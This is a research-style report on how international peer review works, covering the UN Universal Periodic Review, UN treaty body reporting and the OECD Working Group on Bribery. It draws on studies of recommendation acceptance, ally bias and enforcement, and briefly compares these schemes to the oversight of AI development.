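The evidence is strongest for participation, the least demanding step. The UN still advertises 100 percent participation, which Lane and Storey, in *Achieving Universality*, consider an overstatement. Israel tried to boycott its second review, and the United States withdrew from the fourth round. There were also smaller lapses. Cabo Verde submitted no national report in the first round, and Myanmar in 2021 and Nicaragua in 2025 missed the sessions that adopted their reports. Attendance has still been very good for a voluntary process with 193 members.

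Governments have accepted about three-quarters of recommendations in every completed round, but acceptance rates are a poor measure of how well governments treat people. In the third round, African states accepted 80 percent and the group made up mainly of Western states accepted 70 percent, which few people would take as evidence that rights were safer in Africa. Western governments may face harder requests or take acceptance more seriously.

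States have made documented changes in law and formal commitments, although few can be traced to the review with confidence. The timing is clearest in Sierra Leone, which ratified two conventions on child labour in June 2011, the month after Slovenia recommended it, and set up a child labour unit in its labour ministry. Formal changes like these probably make up a good part of the best results. UPR Info noted that a score of "fully implemented" often meant that a state had ratified a treaty, because ratification is easy to verify. Such a score does not show whether any children left the mines.

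There is little evidence that states changed their conduct. Schmidt's lottery study found no change in overall respect for human rights in review years, and the implementation studies don't separate changes in law from changes in conduct. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission tried to separate them in a tracker, which Lane matched to the UK's third-round recommendations. As of March 2024, the tracker listed 36 subjects. On 17 of them, the Commission found some change in law or policy but limited evidence that people enjoyed their rights more fully. It found moderate progress on two, no progress on eight, and decline on nine.

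## Who criticises whom: allies and rivals in the Universal Periodic Review

Implementation studies count every recommendation the same way, regardless of which state made it. Governments under review pay more attention to the source because they know, for example, which states sell them fighter aircraft and which want their president out of power. Critics of the review consider these relationships its main defect because they encourage selective shaming. Terman and Voeten measured how much such relationships affect what reviewers ask for and which recommendations governments accept.

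### How friends and rivals review one another

Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations from the reviews of 192 countries in the first round and 112 in the second. They regrouped the five verb-based types into three levels of severity. Governments accepted 96 percent of recommendations at level 1, which covers praise and requests that require almost nothing of them, such as sharing best practices. They accepted 84 percent at level 2, which covers requests for some general effort, and 56 percent at level 3, which covers requests for a change in behavior. The scale measures only how much a reviewer asks for, so an angry speech that ends in a vague request still gets a low score.

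They then measured four kinds of tie between each reviewer and the state under review. To measure geopolitical affinity, they placed every country on a line based on its votes in the UN General Assembly. Affinity is the negative of the distance between two countries' positions, so it rises as they vote more alike. The other ties were a formal military alliance, arms sales from one country to the other, and foreign aid, measured as a share of the donor's or the recipient's total.

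On average, only a quarter of the possible reviewers spoke. Friends may differ from rivals in how often they speak and in what they say, so Terman and Voeten first estimated whether a state would speak, and then how severe its recommendations would be.

Countries that voted like the state under review spoke more often and made less demanding recommendations. A reviewer whose voting was one standard deviation closer made recommendations that averaged 0.13 points lower on the three-point scale, about the same as softening one recommendation in eight by one level. Recommendations from military allies were only 0.04 points lower. Those from countries that bought arms from the state under review were 0.08 or 0.09 points lower, depending on the model, while those from countries that sold it arms showed no clear difference.

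Donors also went easier on countries that received a large share of their aid. The estimated effect is 0.82 points for a donor that sends its entire aid budget to one country, so a donor that sent a tenth of its budget there would be about 0.08 points gentler.

At Tunisia's review in 2008, 64 states spoke and more than 50 of them congratulated it on its human rights record. Japan, one of its donors, called Tunisia a model of democracy. France, a donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression. An uprising overthrew Tunisia's government less than three years later.

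### Whose advice governments accept

Friends sometimes make severe recommendations. Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 from military allies and 339 from arms suppliers, out of almost 17,000. To see whether governments respond differently to friends, they compared recommendations of the same severity on the same broad subject. They also gave each reviewer and each reviewed state its own baseline, so that a habitually blunt reviewer or an unusually agreeable government would not distort the results. The table gives their estimates from a model that includes all four ties.

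| Tie between reviewer and state under review | Change in the chance of acceptance, all recommendations | Change, severe recommendations only |
|---|---|---|
| Voting one standard deviation closer at the UN | +6 percentage points | +8 points |
| Reviewer sells the state arms | +5 points | +6 points |
| Formal military alliance | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Reviewer supplies all of the state's aid, compared with none | +9 points | No clear effect |

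An alliance raised acceptance by 3 points when Terman and Voeten left UN voting out of the model. They suggest that countries with similar interests tend to form alliances, which would make the effects of alliances and voting hard to separate. The aid result is weak, since a donor that supplied a fifth of a country's aid would raise acceptance by less than two points, and the effect disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

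Terman and Voeten's figures suggest that what is asked usually matters more than who asks, although they conclude that "the critic matters just as much as the criticism". Moving a recommendation from level 1 to level 3 lowered its chance of acceptance by 28 percentage points. Governments were also 10 points more likely to accept recommendations about women, children and trafficking, whoever made them. UPR Info (2026) reports that governments accepted 2,353 of the 2,967 recommendations from a recent session, or 79 percent, so a friendly reviewer can only affect the minority that a government would otherwise refuse.

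Governments were also more willing to accept advice from reviewers with better human rights records, as constructivists would expect. According to Terman and Voeten, strategic ties had at least as large an effect.

The study describes the recommendations it compared as substantively identical, which slightly overstates their similarity. It sorted them into eight subject categories and three levels of severity. A friend might ask for a new juvenile court while a rival asks for the release of a jailed opposition leader, and both could count as severe recommendations about justice. The government might accept the friend's recommendation because a new court threatens it less than a freed opponent would.

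Friendly states may also make recommendations they know the government will accept. Terman and Voeten note that states under review have an incentive to line up friendly speakers, often on the understanding that they will return the favour. A friendly delegation could easily show its text to the government beforehand. If this is common, governments would accept more of their friends' recommendations even without feeling any pressure to do so.

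### The subjects that friends avoid

In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022), Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun examined more than 57,000 recommendations across 54 issues. They found that rivals press states on issues that threaten a regime's hold on power, while friends raise safer ones.

Suppose a government has jailed opposition candidates and also does little about child labour. A rival will probably demand that it free the candidates, because freeing them would weaken the government and refusing would embarrass it. An ally can bring up child labour instead. Like the rival, it can then say that it raised human rights, but without endangering its defence contracts with the government.

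This finding means that some of the six-point advantage in acceptance may come from friends choosing easier subjects, since broad categories can't fully adjust for that choice. More seriously for the review, it suggests that the countries with the most influence over a government tend not to raise the abuses that keep it in power.

### Why governments criticise at all

Governments frequently criticise other countries' human rights records, even though doing so carries some risk and often achieves nothing. Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, counted how often each country criticised others in the review between 2008 and 2020. France averaged the most, at 190 criticisms a year, followed by Spain with 173 and Canada with 158.

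Terman and Byun attribute this to the rewards that audiences give countries for enforcing norms. A government that criticises an abuser can look like a defender of human rights and a good international citizen. It also wants to keep its allies, so it looks for criticism that earns credit without doing much damage.

Bassan-Nygate tested whether voters provide some of this reward. In a US experiment, respondents read about an imaginary country that violated human rights, and some also read that the US government had criticised it. Those who read about the criticism approved more of the US government's actions and thought the government more committed to human rights. They were also slightly more tolerant of possible violations at home, which suggests that criticising other countries can partly substitute for good conduct.

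Foreign audiences seem to respond similarly. In *Champions and Pariahs*, Bassan-Nygate asked Americans about two other countries, one of which had criticised the other. The criticism improved the critic's image and damaged the target's, and the size of these effects depended on US relations with each country.

The respondents were Americans reading short scenarios, and voters elsewhere may care less. Bassan-Nygate found that governments that criticise more in the Universal Periodic Review tend to win more votes, but this is only a correlation.

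### Does the bias ruin the review?

The amount of criticism a country receives in the Universal Periodic Review seems to reflect its human rights record, even if allies praise one another and rivals exaggerate. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* examined 311 reviews. It scored each country from 0 to 14 for respecting freedoms such as speech, assembly and religion, then counted the recommendations on civil and political rights that asked for action. Each extra point went with about 3.7 fewer recommendations, after allowing for the size of the country and the low numbers in early sessions. A country at the bottom of the scale would therefore receive about 50 more than a similar country at the top, although the count includes some recommendations twice because they touch on two subjects.

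Countries with poor records on women's rights also received more recommendations about women. But demanding recommendations did not make up a clearly larger share of those that abusive governments received, so these governments mostly got more recommendations of every kind.

Some regional bias remained. European countries received about 11 more civil and political recommendations than others with the same score, and Latin American countries about 7 fewer. The overall pattern probably holds despite individual reviewers' bias because the review is open to all states. A government can fill much of the speakers' list with friends, as happened in Tunisia's review, but it can't stop its rivals from taking part.

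The review can therefore identify abusers and still fail to influence them. A government may even gain support at home when a rival criticises it. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) found that American criticism raised support for China's government among citizens who would not have chosen to read it.

Terman and Voeten argue that allies take a risk by criticising. A government can therefore learn from an ally's criticism that the ally cares enough to let the relationship suffer, which the government may not have known. It already knows what happens in its own prisons, and the review rarely uncovers new abuses.

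To take some invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its main arms supplier would reduce sales over torture. A supplier that cared this much would criticise torture in half of its reviews, and one that did not would do so in 5 percent of them. If the supplier criticises, the chance that it cares becomes

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

or 71 percent. A rival might criticise in 95 percent of reviews if it cared about torture and 90 percent if it did not. After hearing the rival, the government would raise its estimate only from 20 to 21 percent.

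The ally's criticism is therefore informative only if allies who do not care usually keep quiet. Bassan-Nygate's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, because American respondents rewarded their government for criticising another country even when it was a US ally. If the hope of such rewards led an indifferent supplier to criticise in 30 percent of its reviews, the 71 percent in the example would fall to 29. But voters who applaud criticism of torture might later demand an end to arms sales, and Terman and Voeten name public outrage as one reason a government might be willing to risk an alliance.

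Their results fit this theory only in part. The arms finding is the best evidence for it, since a government that depends on a supplier for weapons has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it. Similar voting at the UN is harder to interpret. Governments that vote alike may agree about what counts as an abuse, and could accept each other's advice for that reason rather than to protect the relationship. Military alliances should be among the most valuable ties, yet they made no clear difference once the model included voting.

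Agreement about the norm seems to matter. In an interview for CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman said criticism is most likely to work when the target is a strong ally and both countries accept the norm. Uganda depended on Western donors but still passed an anti-homosexuality law after they condemned the bill and suspended aid.

The study also measures only whether governments accept recommendations, not whether they carry them out. Terman and Voeten treat acceptance as a meaningful sign of compliance because it is a public commitment that campaigners can use later. But a government that accepts a recommendation mainly to please an ally gets what it wants by accepting, and has reason to carry it out only if the ally chooses to check later.

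Even on the most favourable reading, allies can have this kind of influence only if they are willing to criticise each other. In 2015, when reporters asked about Saudi Arabia's nomination to chair a UN human rights panel, a US State Department official welcomed the idea and said, "We're close allies". Terman and Voeten think Saudi Arabia might respond to criticism from such an ally, but they warn that its allies' silence could embolden it. Terman later wrote in Public Seminar that criticism from friends is more effective but harder to mobilise, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to work.

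Criticism also influences a state only if the state values its relationship with the reviewer. A pariah state has few allies to lose, and a country that supplies arms and aid to others but needs little from them can disregard most of its reviewers. The same problem would affect any review of the few countries where companies build frontier AI.

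## Reporting to UN human rights treaty bodies

In the UN's older system of human rights review, independent experts, rather than other governments, question each country. Nine core UN treaties cover subjects such as torture, racial discrimination and the rights of children. Each has its own committee of experts, or treaty body, and most require regular reports from governments. The experts cannot punish a government that ignores them. Even so, torture and discrimination against women seem to decline slightly in countries that go through the process repeatedly, probably in part because campaigners and politicians in those countries use what the experts publish.

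### From the report to the recommendations

A review begins with a report in which the government explains what it has done through its laws, courts and ministries to carry out the treaty. Traditionally, the committee replied with a "list of issues", written questions for the government to answer before the two sides met. Under a simplified procedure that the General Assembly encouraged in 2014, the committee sends its questions first and the government's answers count as its report. Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, think the simplified procedure helped make reports more responsive to earlier criticism. It also leaves governments less room to pad their reports with material such as long extracts from legislation.

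Campaigners can send the committee a shadow report with their own account of the events the government describes. After Ecuador reported to the Committee Against Torture in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence contradicted the government's version with its own account of ill-treatment in detention. The committee raised the discrepancies in its conclusions.

The government's delegation then meets the committee in Geneva for two or three sessions of three hours each. A rapporteur, the member assigned to that country, points out missing information, conflicts between national law and the treaty, and earlier recommendations the government has not acted on. Other members follow with questions. The tone is usually polite, but in 2016 a French member of the Human Rights Committee, which monitors civil and political rights, complained that Colombia's delegation had been vague and evasive.

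After reviewing a state's report, the committee publishes its concluding observations, which include recommendations. Committees could not do this in the 1980s because a bloc of members coordinated by the Soviet Union opposed passing judgment on individual states. Most commentators agree that the recommendations are not legally binding. Committees can pick out urgent recommendations and ask the state for an update on them before its next report. The committees' chairs have discussed grading governments on these updates, but Creamer and Simmons advise against it because governments might focus on avoiding low marks instead of engaging with the advice.

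A treaty body review lasts six to nine hours and has far fewer speakers than the Universal Periodic Review, so members can follow up on evasive answers. The experts also concentrate on a single treaty, and the procedure has no step in which the government sorts their recommendations into accepted and noted. But the experts control no aid or arms sales, and their independence has limits. States nominate and elect them, they are unpaid, and almost half of those elected by 2000 had been government employees.

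### Studying reports instead of ratification

Some early research on whether countries behaved better after joining a treaty was discouraging. *The domestic effectiveness of international human rights monitoring in established democracies* (Krommendijk, 2015) lists Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) among the studies that found hardly any benefit and sometimes harm. A common explanation is that states have little reason to police how other states treat their own citizens. Fariss's corrected scores suggest that stricter monitoring may account for part of the poor result.

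Ratification is also a crude measure of how much contact a government has had with a treaty body. In June 2011, according to Creamer and Simmons, 30 of the 147 parties to the torture convention had never sent the committee a first report, and Somalia's was 20 years late. A study of ratification would count Somalia the same as a country that the committee had already questioned four times.

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Simmons and Creamer (2019) used states' reports to the Committee Against Torture to test whether taking part in the reporting process affected how widespread torture and inhumane treatment were. Countries that reported more frequently did better. The improvement built up over repeated rounds, and Creamer and Simmons later described effects of this kind as modest but clearly detectable. Their 2018 study of the women's rights committee found a similar pattern for discrimination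 against women.

Creamer and Simmons used several statistical techniques to establish cause and effect, but governments largely decide for themselves whether to report. A growing commitment to reform could therefore still explain both the reports and the better conduct.

### What might connect a review to a reform

In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons looked for four mechanisms that could explain these results: elite socialisation, learning and capacity building, domestic mobilisation, and law development. Their evidence shows that the conditions for each mechanism exist, but they did not test whether each one improves conduct.

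Elite socialisation means that officials who repeatedly face the experts come to share their standards. To look for signs of this, Creamer and Simmons scored reports submitted under four treaties for candour and for how well each answered the committee's previous recommendations. Both scores generally rose over the decades, though the trend in candour was less clear in recent reports on children's rights and on civil and political rights. Officials may have come to share the experts' standards, or they may have learned to write what committees want to read.

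Committees have changed their approach too. In reviews of five Latin American countries, members were often deferential during the Cold War, and some became confrontational in the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the 2010s most used technical, problem-solving language, which psychological research suggests is more persuasive.

Some governments want to comply but do not know how. At Chile's review in 2018, a member of the women's rights committee suggested prosecuting human traffickers under money-laundering laws, as Argentina had begun to do. Such advice helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, so Creamer and Simmons looked at whom Latin American governments sent to Geneva. Besides diplomats, the delegations often included judges, police chiefs and civil servants from the relevant ministries.

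Reporting may also lead governments to collect information they would not otherwise have. In 1990 fewer than 10 percent of reports to the Human Rights Committee contained relevant statistics, and the share rose clearly between about 1995 and 2005. Creamer and Simmons could not tell whether the figures were accurate. But once a government publishes a figure, such as the number of deaths in custody, campaigners can challenge it.

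The evidence on domestic mobilisation comes from campaigners, newspapers and parliaments. Committees now receive more shadow reports per government report than they used to, and these increasingly come from groups based in the country under review. In Latin America, local press coverage, which was often critical of the government, jumped in the year of a review and stayed above its earlier level the next year. Argentine legislators cited the torture committee in 2014 when they called for prison reform, and Mexican legislators drew on the women's rights committee to amend a law on violence against women. Creamer and Simmons chose the region partly because it had active campaigners, relatively democratic institutions and some press freedom, so a review in a closed country may not get the same publicity.

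Courts can also give a recommendation legal force. After 107 suspected gang members died in a Honduran prison, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Honduras in 2012 to change its law on unlawful association, as three committees had recommended. In another judgment that year, on Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation, the court cited 22 concluding observations. The European Court of Human Rights also cites the committees, though less often. But governments do not always obey these courts, and the judges might have reached the same decisions without the committees.

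### What three democracies did with the advice

Krommendijk tracked more than 1,000 recommendations to the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland from the mid-1990s, using government documents and 175 interviews. He counted a recommendation as effective only if it had at least partly caused a new measure. Signs of this included a government document linking the two, a short gap between them, and campaigners' use of the recommendation in their lobbying. If the government had announced the measure before the recommendation, he treated that as evidence against a causal link.

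By this test, the recommendations contributed to 74 measures, or about 6 per 100 recommendations. This is far below the 48 percent that UPR Info reported for the Universal Periodic Review, but UPR Info also counted reforms that governments would have made anyway. Most of the ineffective recommendations were vague. The committee on economic and social rights, for example, told Finland to "continue strengthening" its mechanisms against discrimination. Governments usually answered such advice by pointing to what they were already doing. They also rejected some of the clearer recommendations. New Zealand, for example, kept electroshock weapons for its police.

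The best-known success is New Zealand changing its law on hitting children. In 1997 and again in 2003, the Committee on the Rights of the Child called for a ban on corporal punishment. Three days after the second recommendation, Bradford, a Green member of parliament, announced a bill to remove the legal defence for parents who used "reasonable force". Christian groups and much of the public opposed it. Children's organisations, some of which had been lobbying since before 1997, advised Bradford and used the recommendations to support their case with ministers. Parliament passed the law in 2007. Bradford said the committee had prompted her to act, but a detailed study of the campaign credited a combination of influences.

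Finland's children's ombudsman has a similar history. Finns had been discussing the post since the 1980s, and the committee recommended it in 1996. In 2000 the government still thought the post was unlikely to be created, but campaigners kept raising the subject, and the ombudsman took office in 2005. Krommendijk concludes that the recommendation helped speed up a change that already had domestic support.

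Governments occasionally acted without much lobbying when the change was easy to make. A Dutch official used a recommendation to propose abolishing life imprisonment for minors, a sentence that no court had ever imposed. The official expected no resistance from the minister or parliament, and the Netherlands abolished the sentence in 2005.

The committees' reputations explained very little of their influence. One Dutch official compared the committee on economic and social rights to a "kangaroo court", and New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, placed the committee on racial discrimination "on the outer edges of the UN system". Officials thought best of the Human Rights Committee, yet it contributed to only four measures. The children's committee contributed to 33, although officials were at least as critical of it as of the others. Krommendijk attributes the difference to the strength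 of children's organisations. The children's committee's recommendations came up in 56 Dutch parliamentary records, compared with 44 for the other five committees together.

These totals overstate the children's committee's advantage, because it also made by far the most recommendations.

| Committee | Recommendations to the three countries | Measures they contributed to | Measures per 100 recommendations |
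|---|---|---|---|
| Children's rights | 401 | 33 | 8 |
| Torture | 109 | 9 | 8 |
| Racial discrimination | 154 | 10 | 6 |
| Discrimination against women | 224 | 14 | 6 |
| Civil and political rights | 109 | 4 | 4 |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 185 | 0 | 0 |

Krommendijk warns that the totals are approximate, since one paragraph often contains several recommendations. Still, the torture committee did about as well as the children's committee with much less lobbying. Officials in New Zealand and, to a lesser extent, Finland also took it more seriously than the other committees. After its 2009 review, New Zealand replaced many staff at its police complaints authority, whose chair worried about how the committee's criticism would affect the authority's image. A prison official who had attended the review later organised human rights training for staff. These cases suggest that respect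 for the experts can matter, but nine measures are too few to show how often.

The histories of individual reforms are therefore better evidence that domestic mobilisation matters than the comparison between committees. Krommendijk's separate study of a case with little lobbying, *Just 'a little UN Committee' or important policy driver?*, found that the women's rights committee had not driven changes in policy or law in New Zealand, and attributed this to the absence of domestic mobilisation. The 2015 count lists three measures there for that committee, but it includes measures to which a recommendation only contributed.

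### Do the findings conflict?

Although governments ignored most of the committees' recommendations, their overall conduct could still have improved slightly. Krommendijk's 74 measures amount to between one and two a year for each country. Change at that pace could build up over several rounds of review, as Creamer and Simmons found for torture. Both studies also found that people within a country can use what the process produces.

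They differ more on elite socialisation. Creamer and Simmons infer it partly from reports that have become more candid and responsive, while Krommendijk asked officials what they thought and heard a good deal of contempt. His evidence is more direct, but it comes from countries whose reputations were already secure. He chose them because their free media, active campaigners and capable ministries made review likely to work. Those same strengths may mean that criticism from a treaty body does little damage to a government's standing. New democracies may have more to prove, and in their 2015 study Creamer and Simmons found that newly democratic governments were much more likely to submit highly responsive reports.

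Mobilisation can also make persuasion harder. Campaigners give the experts information that governments leave out, but officials in New Zealand complained that the women's rights committee relied on unsupported claims from campaigners. Several other governments, including China and Singapore, have complained about the treaty bodies in similar terms. Relying heavily on shadow reports may therefore make a committee more useful to campaigners but less credible to the ministry it is trying to persuade.

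### Late reports and too little money

Many governments miss their deadlines. In June 2011, 122 of the 147 parties to the torture convention had at least one overdue periodic report, although the committee had given some of them a later date. Creamer and Simmons think a lack of administrative capacity explains this better than the "reporting fatigue" from too many treaties that critics often blame. They found that states that had joined more treaties were more likely to report. Committees have also begun to consider campaigners' reports on countries whose governments send nothing, so governments can no longer count on avoiding scrutiny by not reporting.

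The committees struggle to keep up even with the reports they receive, which averaged 129 a year by 2017. Governments sometimes waited more than a year for a response, and the backlog would be longer if every state reported on time. Budget cuts in 2019 meant that meetings might be cancelled, and the children's committee had already stopped following up on its recommendations between reviews because it lacked the resources.

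The UN ran short of money again in 2025 and 2026. Cancelled or postponed reviews could do lasting harm if the benefits depend on repetition, as the torture study suggests. For that reason, Creamer and Simmons opposed a proposal to save work by having all the committees review a state together once every seven or eight years. They argued that officials, journalists and campaigners would lose interest between reviews.

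## The OECD Working Group on Bribery

Unlike most human rights abuses, bribery abroad can directly take business from other countries' exporters. If a French company bribes a minister abroad to win a contract, a German competitor may lose it. Since 1999 the OECD Working Group on Bribery has reviewed how its members enforce their laws against bribing foreign officials. Delegates describe strong pressure from their peers, yet about a third of the 46 member countries have never reported punishing anyone for foreign bribery.

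### Why governments tolerate bribery abroad

Imagine two countries, each with one company bidding for a power station contract that will earn the winner $100 million. If neither company bribes, each has an even chance of winning, worth $50 million on average. If only one pays a $10 million bribe, it wins and keeps $90 million. If both pay, the odds are even and each can expect $40 million on average after the bribe. Each country is therefore $40 million better off letting its company bribe, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither company bribed than if both did.

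A government that learns another country enforces its bribery law may still be tempted to let its own firms bribe. Review has to leave governments worse off for tolerating bribery. Otherwise, they will resist the temptation only if they expect their firms to compete for many contracts and are ready to stop enforcing when a partner cheats. A government deciding whether to make its AI developers delay a release for safety tests faces a similar choice.

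The United States banned foreign bribery by its companies in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977. At the time, many European governments let companies deduct bribes from their taxes. After years of American lobbying, governments agreed to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. Its members must make foreign bribery a crime, and Article 5 forbids them to let national economic interest or relations with another state influence an investigation.

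### How a review works

The group reviews countries in increasingly demanding phases. Phase 1 covers the text of the law, Phase 2 how the country applies it, and Phase 3 whether prosecutors bring cases. Phase 4 began in 2016 and focuses on enforcement and weaknesses that earlier examiners found.

Under the OECD's (2023) Phase 4 rules, the country under review first answers a questionnaire. Two other member countries then send two experts each, who visit for two to four days with OECD staff. They meet officials, judges, members of parliament, companies and campaigners. Government officials may sit in on the sessions with people outside government, but they should not intervene. A witness who fears retaliation may say less in front of them.

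The staff draft a report, and the whole group debates it in three readings. It decides by "consensus minus one", meaning everyone except the country under review must agree. That country can have its objections printed but can't veto the report. Even Russia, which the OECD suspended from most of the group's work in 2022, remains subject to monitoring, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page.

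The OECD publishes the report as soon as possible, and the government must translate and publish the main parts within two months. Within two years the government reports back in writing. The group then marks each recommendation as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented, which nobody does officially in the Universal Periodic Review.

The ratings can still overstate how much a government has changed. The OECD (2022) recorded five of nine recommendations to the United States as fully implemented, three as partially implemented and one as not implemented. One of the five invited the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, to consider consolidating its policies on encouraging cooperation. The SEC considered it and issued nothing new. Frazier's hypothetical country similarly received full marks for "considering" abolition of the death penalty.

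### Dealing with laggards

If a country still falls short, the group can repeat the evaluation or take other listed measures, in any order. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of the March 2025 meeting shows that the group routinely uses the milder measures.

| Measure | Countries concerned in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Letter from the chair to a minister | Norway, Spain |
| Progress report on a faster timetable | Germany |
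| Invitation to the country's ambassador | Denmark, whose reports were late |
| Plan of action for the group to assess | Hungary, Mexico, Poland (whose plan it judged insufficient) |
| Small group of members to monitor progress | Hungary |
| Visit by a technical or high-level mission | Peru, Slovenia |

Technical missions discuss how to fix a problem, while high-level missions take the group's concerns to ministers. The group can also issue a public statement or publicly bar a country from the next phase. Its most commercially threatening measure is a warning that a country's poor record may justify extra checks on all its companies. This warning is the closest the group comes to a financial blacklist, because investors and customers may act on it even if ministers do not. The group must first give the warning in private.

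Germany's case shows how hard it is to credit these measures with a reform. In March 2025 the group asked Germany for a faster report on reforms to corporate liability. In April 2026 Germany introduced a bill to raise the maximum fine from €10 million to €40 million for a company whose manager commits an intentional offence, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. But that same month the EU adopted a directive requiring minimum levels of penalties for corruption.

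### The United Kingdom before the Bribery Act

The United Kingdom went through several of these steps. In 2005 the group's examiners criticised Britain's old bribery laws, partly because they made it very hard to convict a company. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, after warnings that the Saudis might stop cooperating against terrorism. The group expressed serious concern in January 2007 and ordered a repeat evaluation in March.

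Examiners returned to London in 2008. In October the group demanded a new law and warned that the delay might lead business partners and development banks to make extra checks on British companies. In April 2010 Parliament passed the Bribery Act, which made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery.

Jongen, who studied the group through a survey and interviews, attributes the new law to the threat against British companies, but also notes that it followed a scandal. There were other causes too. In 1998 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended replacing the old offences. American authorities had also been investigating BAE, which pleaded guilty in a US court about a month before the Act passed. The group's warning probably sped up a reform that had stalled for a decade, but how much it contributed is unclear from the dates alone.

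### What delegates told Jongen

In 2015 Jongen sent her survey to 192 delegates and OECD staff members, and 74 replied. She also interviewed 15 delegates and two staff members between 2014 and 2020. She asked whether the group made states' conduct visible, put pressure on states and helped them learn.

Eighty-four percent of respondents agreed that without the Working Group, it would be difficult to find out what other countries were doing. About 76 percent thought it exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, but only 51 percent thought so for public pressure. Just under 70 percent gave similar ratings to its promotion of mutual learning and international cooperation. Respondents rated its technical assistance much lower.

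When asked whether they felt under pressure to act on recommendations, 90 percent of the delegates who answered said they did. One delegate told Jongen that having to repeat an evaluation was "the very worst of the bad things" the country could face. Repeat evaluations take up officials' time in several ministries, so even the threat of one has prompted some governments to make at least minimal efforts.

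The pressure often affects only the delegates who attend the meetings. A justice ministry that sends delegates to Paris may cooperate while the finance ministry takes little notice. One delegate told the government about a negative report and found that it "hardly caused a stir". Learning is also limited, since a prosecutor who returns from Paris with new investigative techniques still needs staff and money to use them.

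After a scandal, ministers who ignored a report may suddenly want a reform, and the report already recommends one. Delegates also use the group's recommendations in arguments with less supportive departments. A review may therefore take several years to have a visible effect, which a count of reforms after two years would miss.

Jongen concludes that peer review helps governments that already want to enforce the law, but seldom creates the political will to do so. Her evidence is participants' perceptions. Most of the people she contacted did not reply, and she did not survey the politicians who set prosecutors' budgets. Still, delegates had little reason to exaggerate their governments' indifference, so their testimony on that point is more convincing than their praise for the group.

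### Who enforces the law

By the end of 2024, members had imposed criminal sanctions for foreign bribery on at least 752 people and 315 companies, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). They had imposed another 201 administrative or civil sanctions. Sixteen members had reported no sanctions of any kind. The rate of new criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024.

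The figures for individual countries are very uneven.

| Country | Enforcement record |
|---|---|
| United States | Justice Department settled 8 corporate cases in 2023 and 9 in 2024 |
| United Kingdom | In May 2026, first deferred prosecution agreement since 2021 |
| Mexico | No foreign bribery investigations as of March 2025 |

The US figures come from the law firm Paul, Weiss. They count settlements, including deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors suspend charges while a company meets agreed conditions. The British entry covers only deferred prosecution agreements, so the two rows are not directly comparable. But the concentration is clear from other figures too. The members together sanctioned an average of about 12 companies a year in criminal proceedings between 1999 and 2024, while the US Justice Department alone settled with 11 in the two years to October 2022.

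Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, counted seven active enforcers in 2018 and four in 2020. Some inactive countries have few exporters and perhaps little bribery to punish. But Jongen points out that many countries with large export sectors do not actively enforce the law either.

### Did American prosecutors do the work?

Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, offer a rival explanation for why some countries enforce their foreign bribery laws and others do not. The United States can prosecute many foreign companies, including those that list shares on its exchanges. Kaczmarek and Newman found that countries whose companies had faced US prosecution were about twenty times more likely to enforce their own laws.

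American cases explain large differences between members that review alone can't easily account for, since every member goes through broadly the same evaluations. Each case affects particular companies and their home governments. It may uncover evidence that local prosecutors can use, and it shows a government that protecting a company at home will not keep it out of court.

Money may add to the incentive. The 11 companies that settled with the Justice Department between October 2020 and October 2022 agreed to pay at least $4.7 billion. The department expected to collect about $2.04 billion of this, because it credited the companies for payments to other American agencies and to authorities in countries such as Brazil, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A government that brought its own case could therefore collect money that might otherwise have gone to the US government.

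But American prosecutors are more likely to pursue companies from large exporting countries, and they often need evidence from foreign authorities, which is easier to get where those authorities already take bribery seriously. A scandal can also lead to cases in two countries at once. German police raided the engineering company Siemens in 2006, two years before it settled with the United States, so the American settlement can't have started the German case.

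Review and prosecution may also depend on each other. The Working Group pushes countries to adopt laws their prosecutors can use, and an American case gives those prosecutors a reason to use them. The best test would be to remove one and keep the other, which is roughly what happened in 2025.

### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in FCPA enforcement to remove what the order called "excessive barriers to American commerce abroad". He told the Attorney General to review existing cases and write new guidelines.

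The group met a month later. The State Department attended but the Justice Department did not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025). Other members expressed concern about what the order meant for the Convention, and the group asked the United States to report back in June. It also invited Denmark's ambassador to its next session because Danish reports were late. This was a stronger step than the group took over the suspension of enforcement by the United States, its leading enforcer, though that may be partly because the American order was only weeks old.

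The pause ended on 9 June, after 119 days, when the Justice Department issued its guidelines. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025) reports that department officials attended the group's meeting in mid-June. They may have ended the pause because they did not want to face their peers without an answer, but the timing alone does not prove it.

The timing is consistent with that but is weak evidence for it. The order had always provided for new guidelines, and officials could have finished them early. Ethixbase360's *Top Five Takeaways from the 2025 FCPA Year in Review Webinar* attributes the early end to an internal review and says only that the timing coincided with the June meeting. Morrison Foerster thinks the Justice Department's return to the group was probably connected to the guidelines, but that does not show that the group caused them. A memo or testimony showing that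 officials chose the date with the meeting in mind would be stronger evidence.

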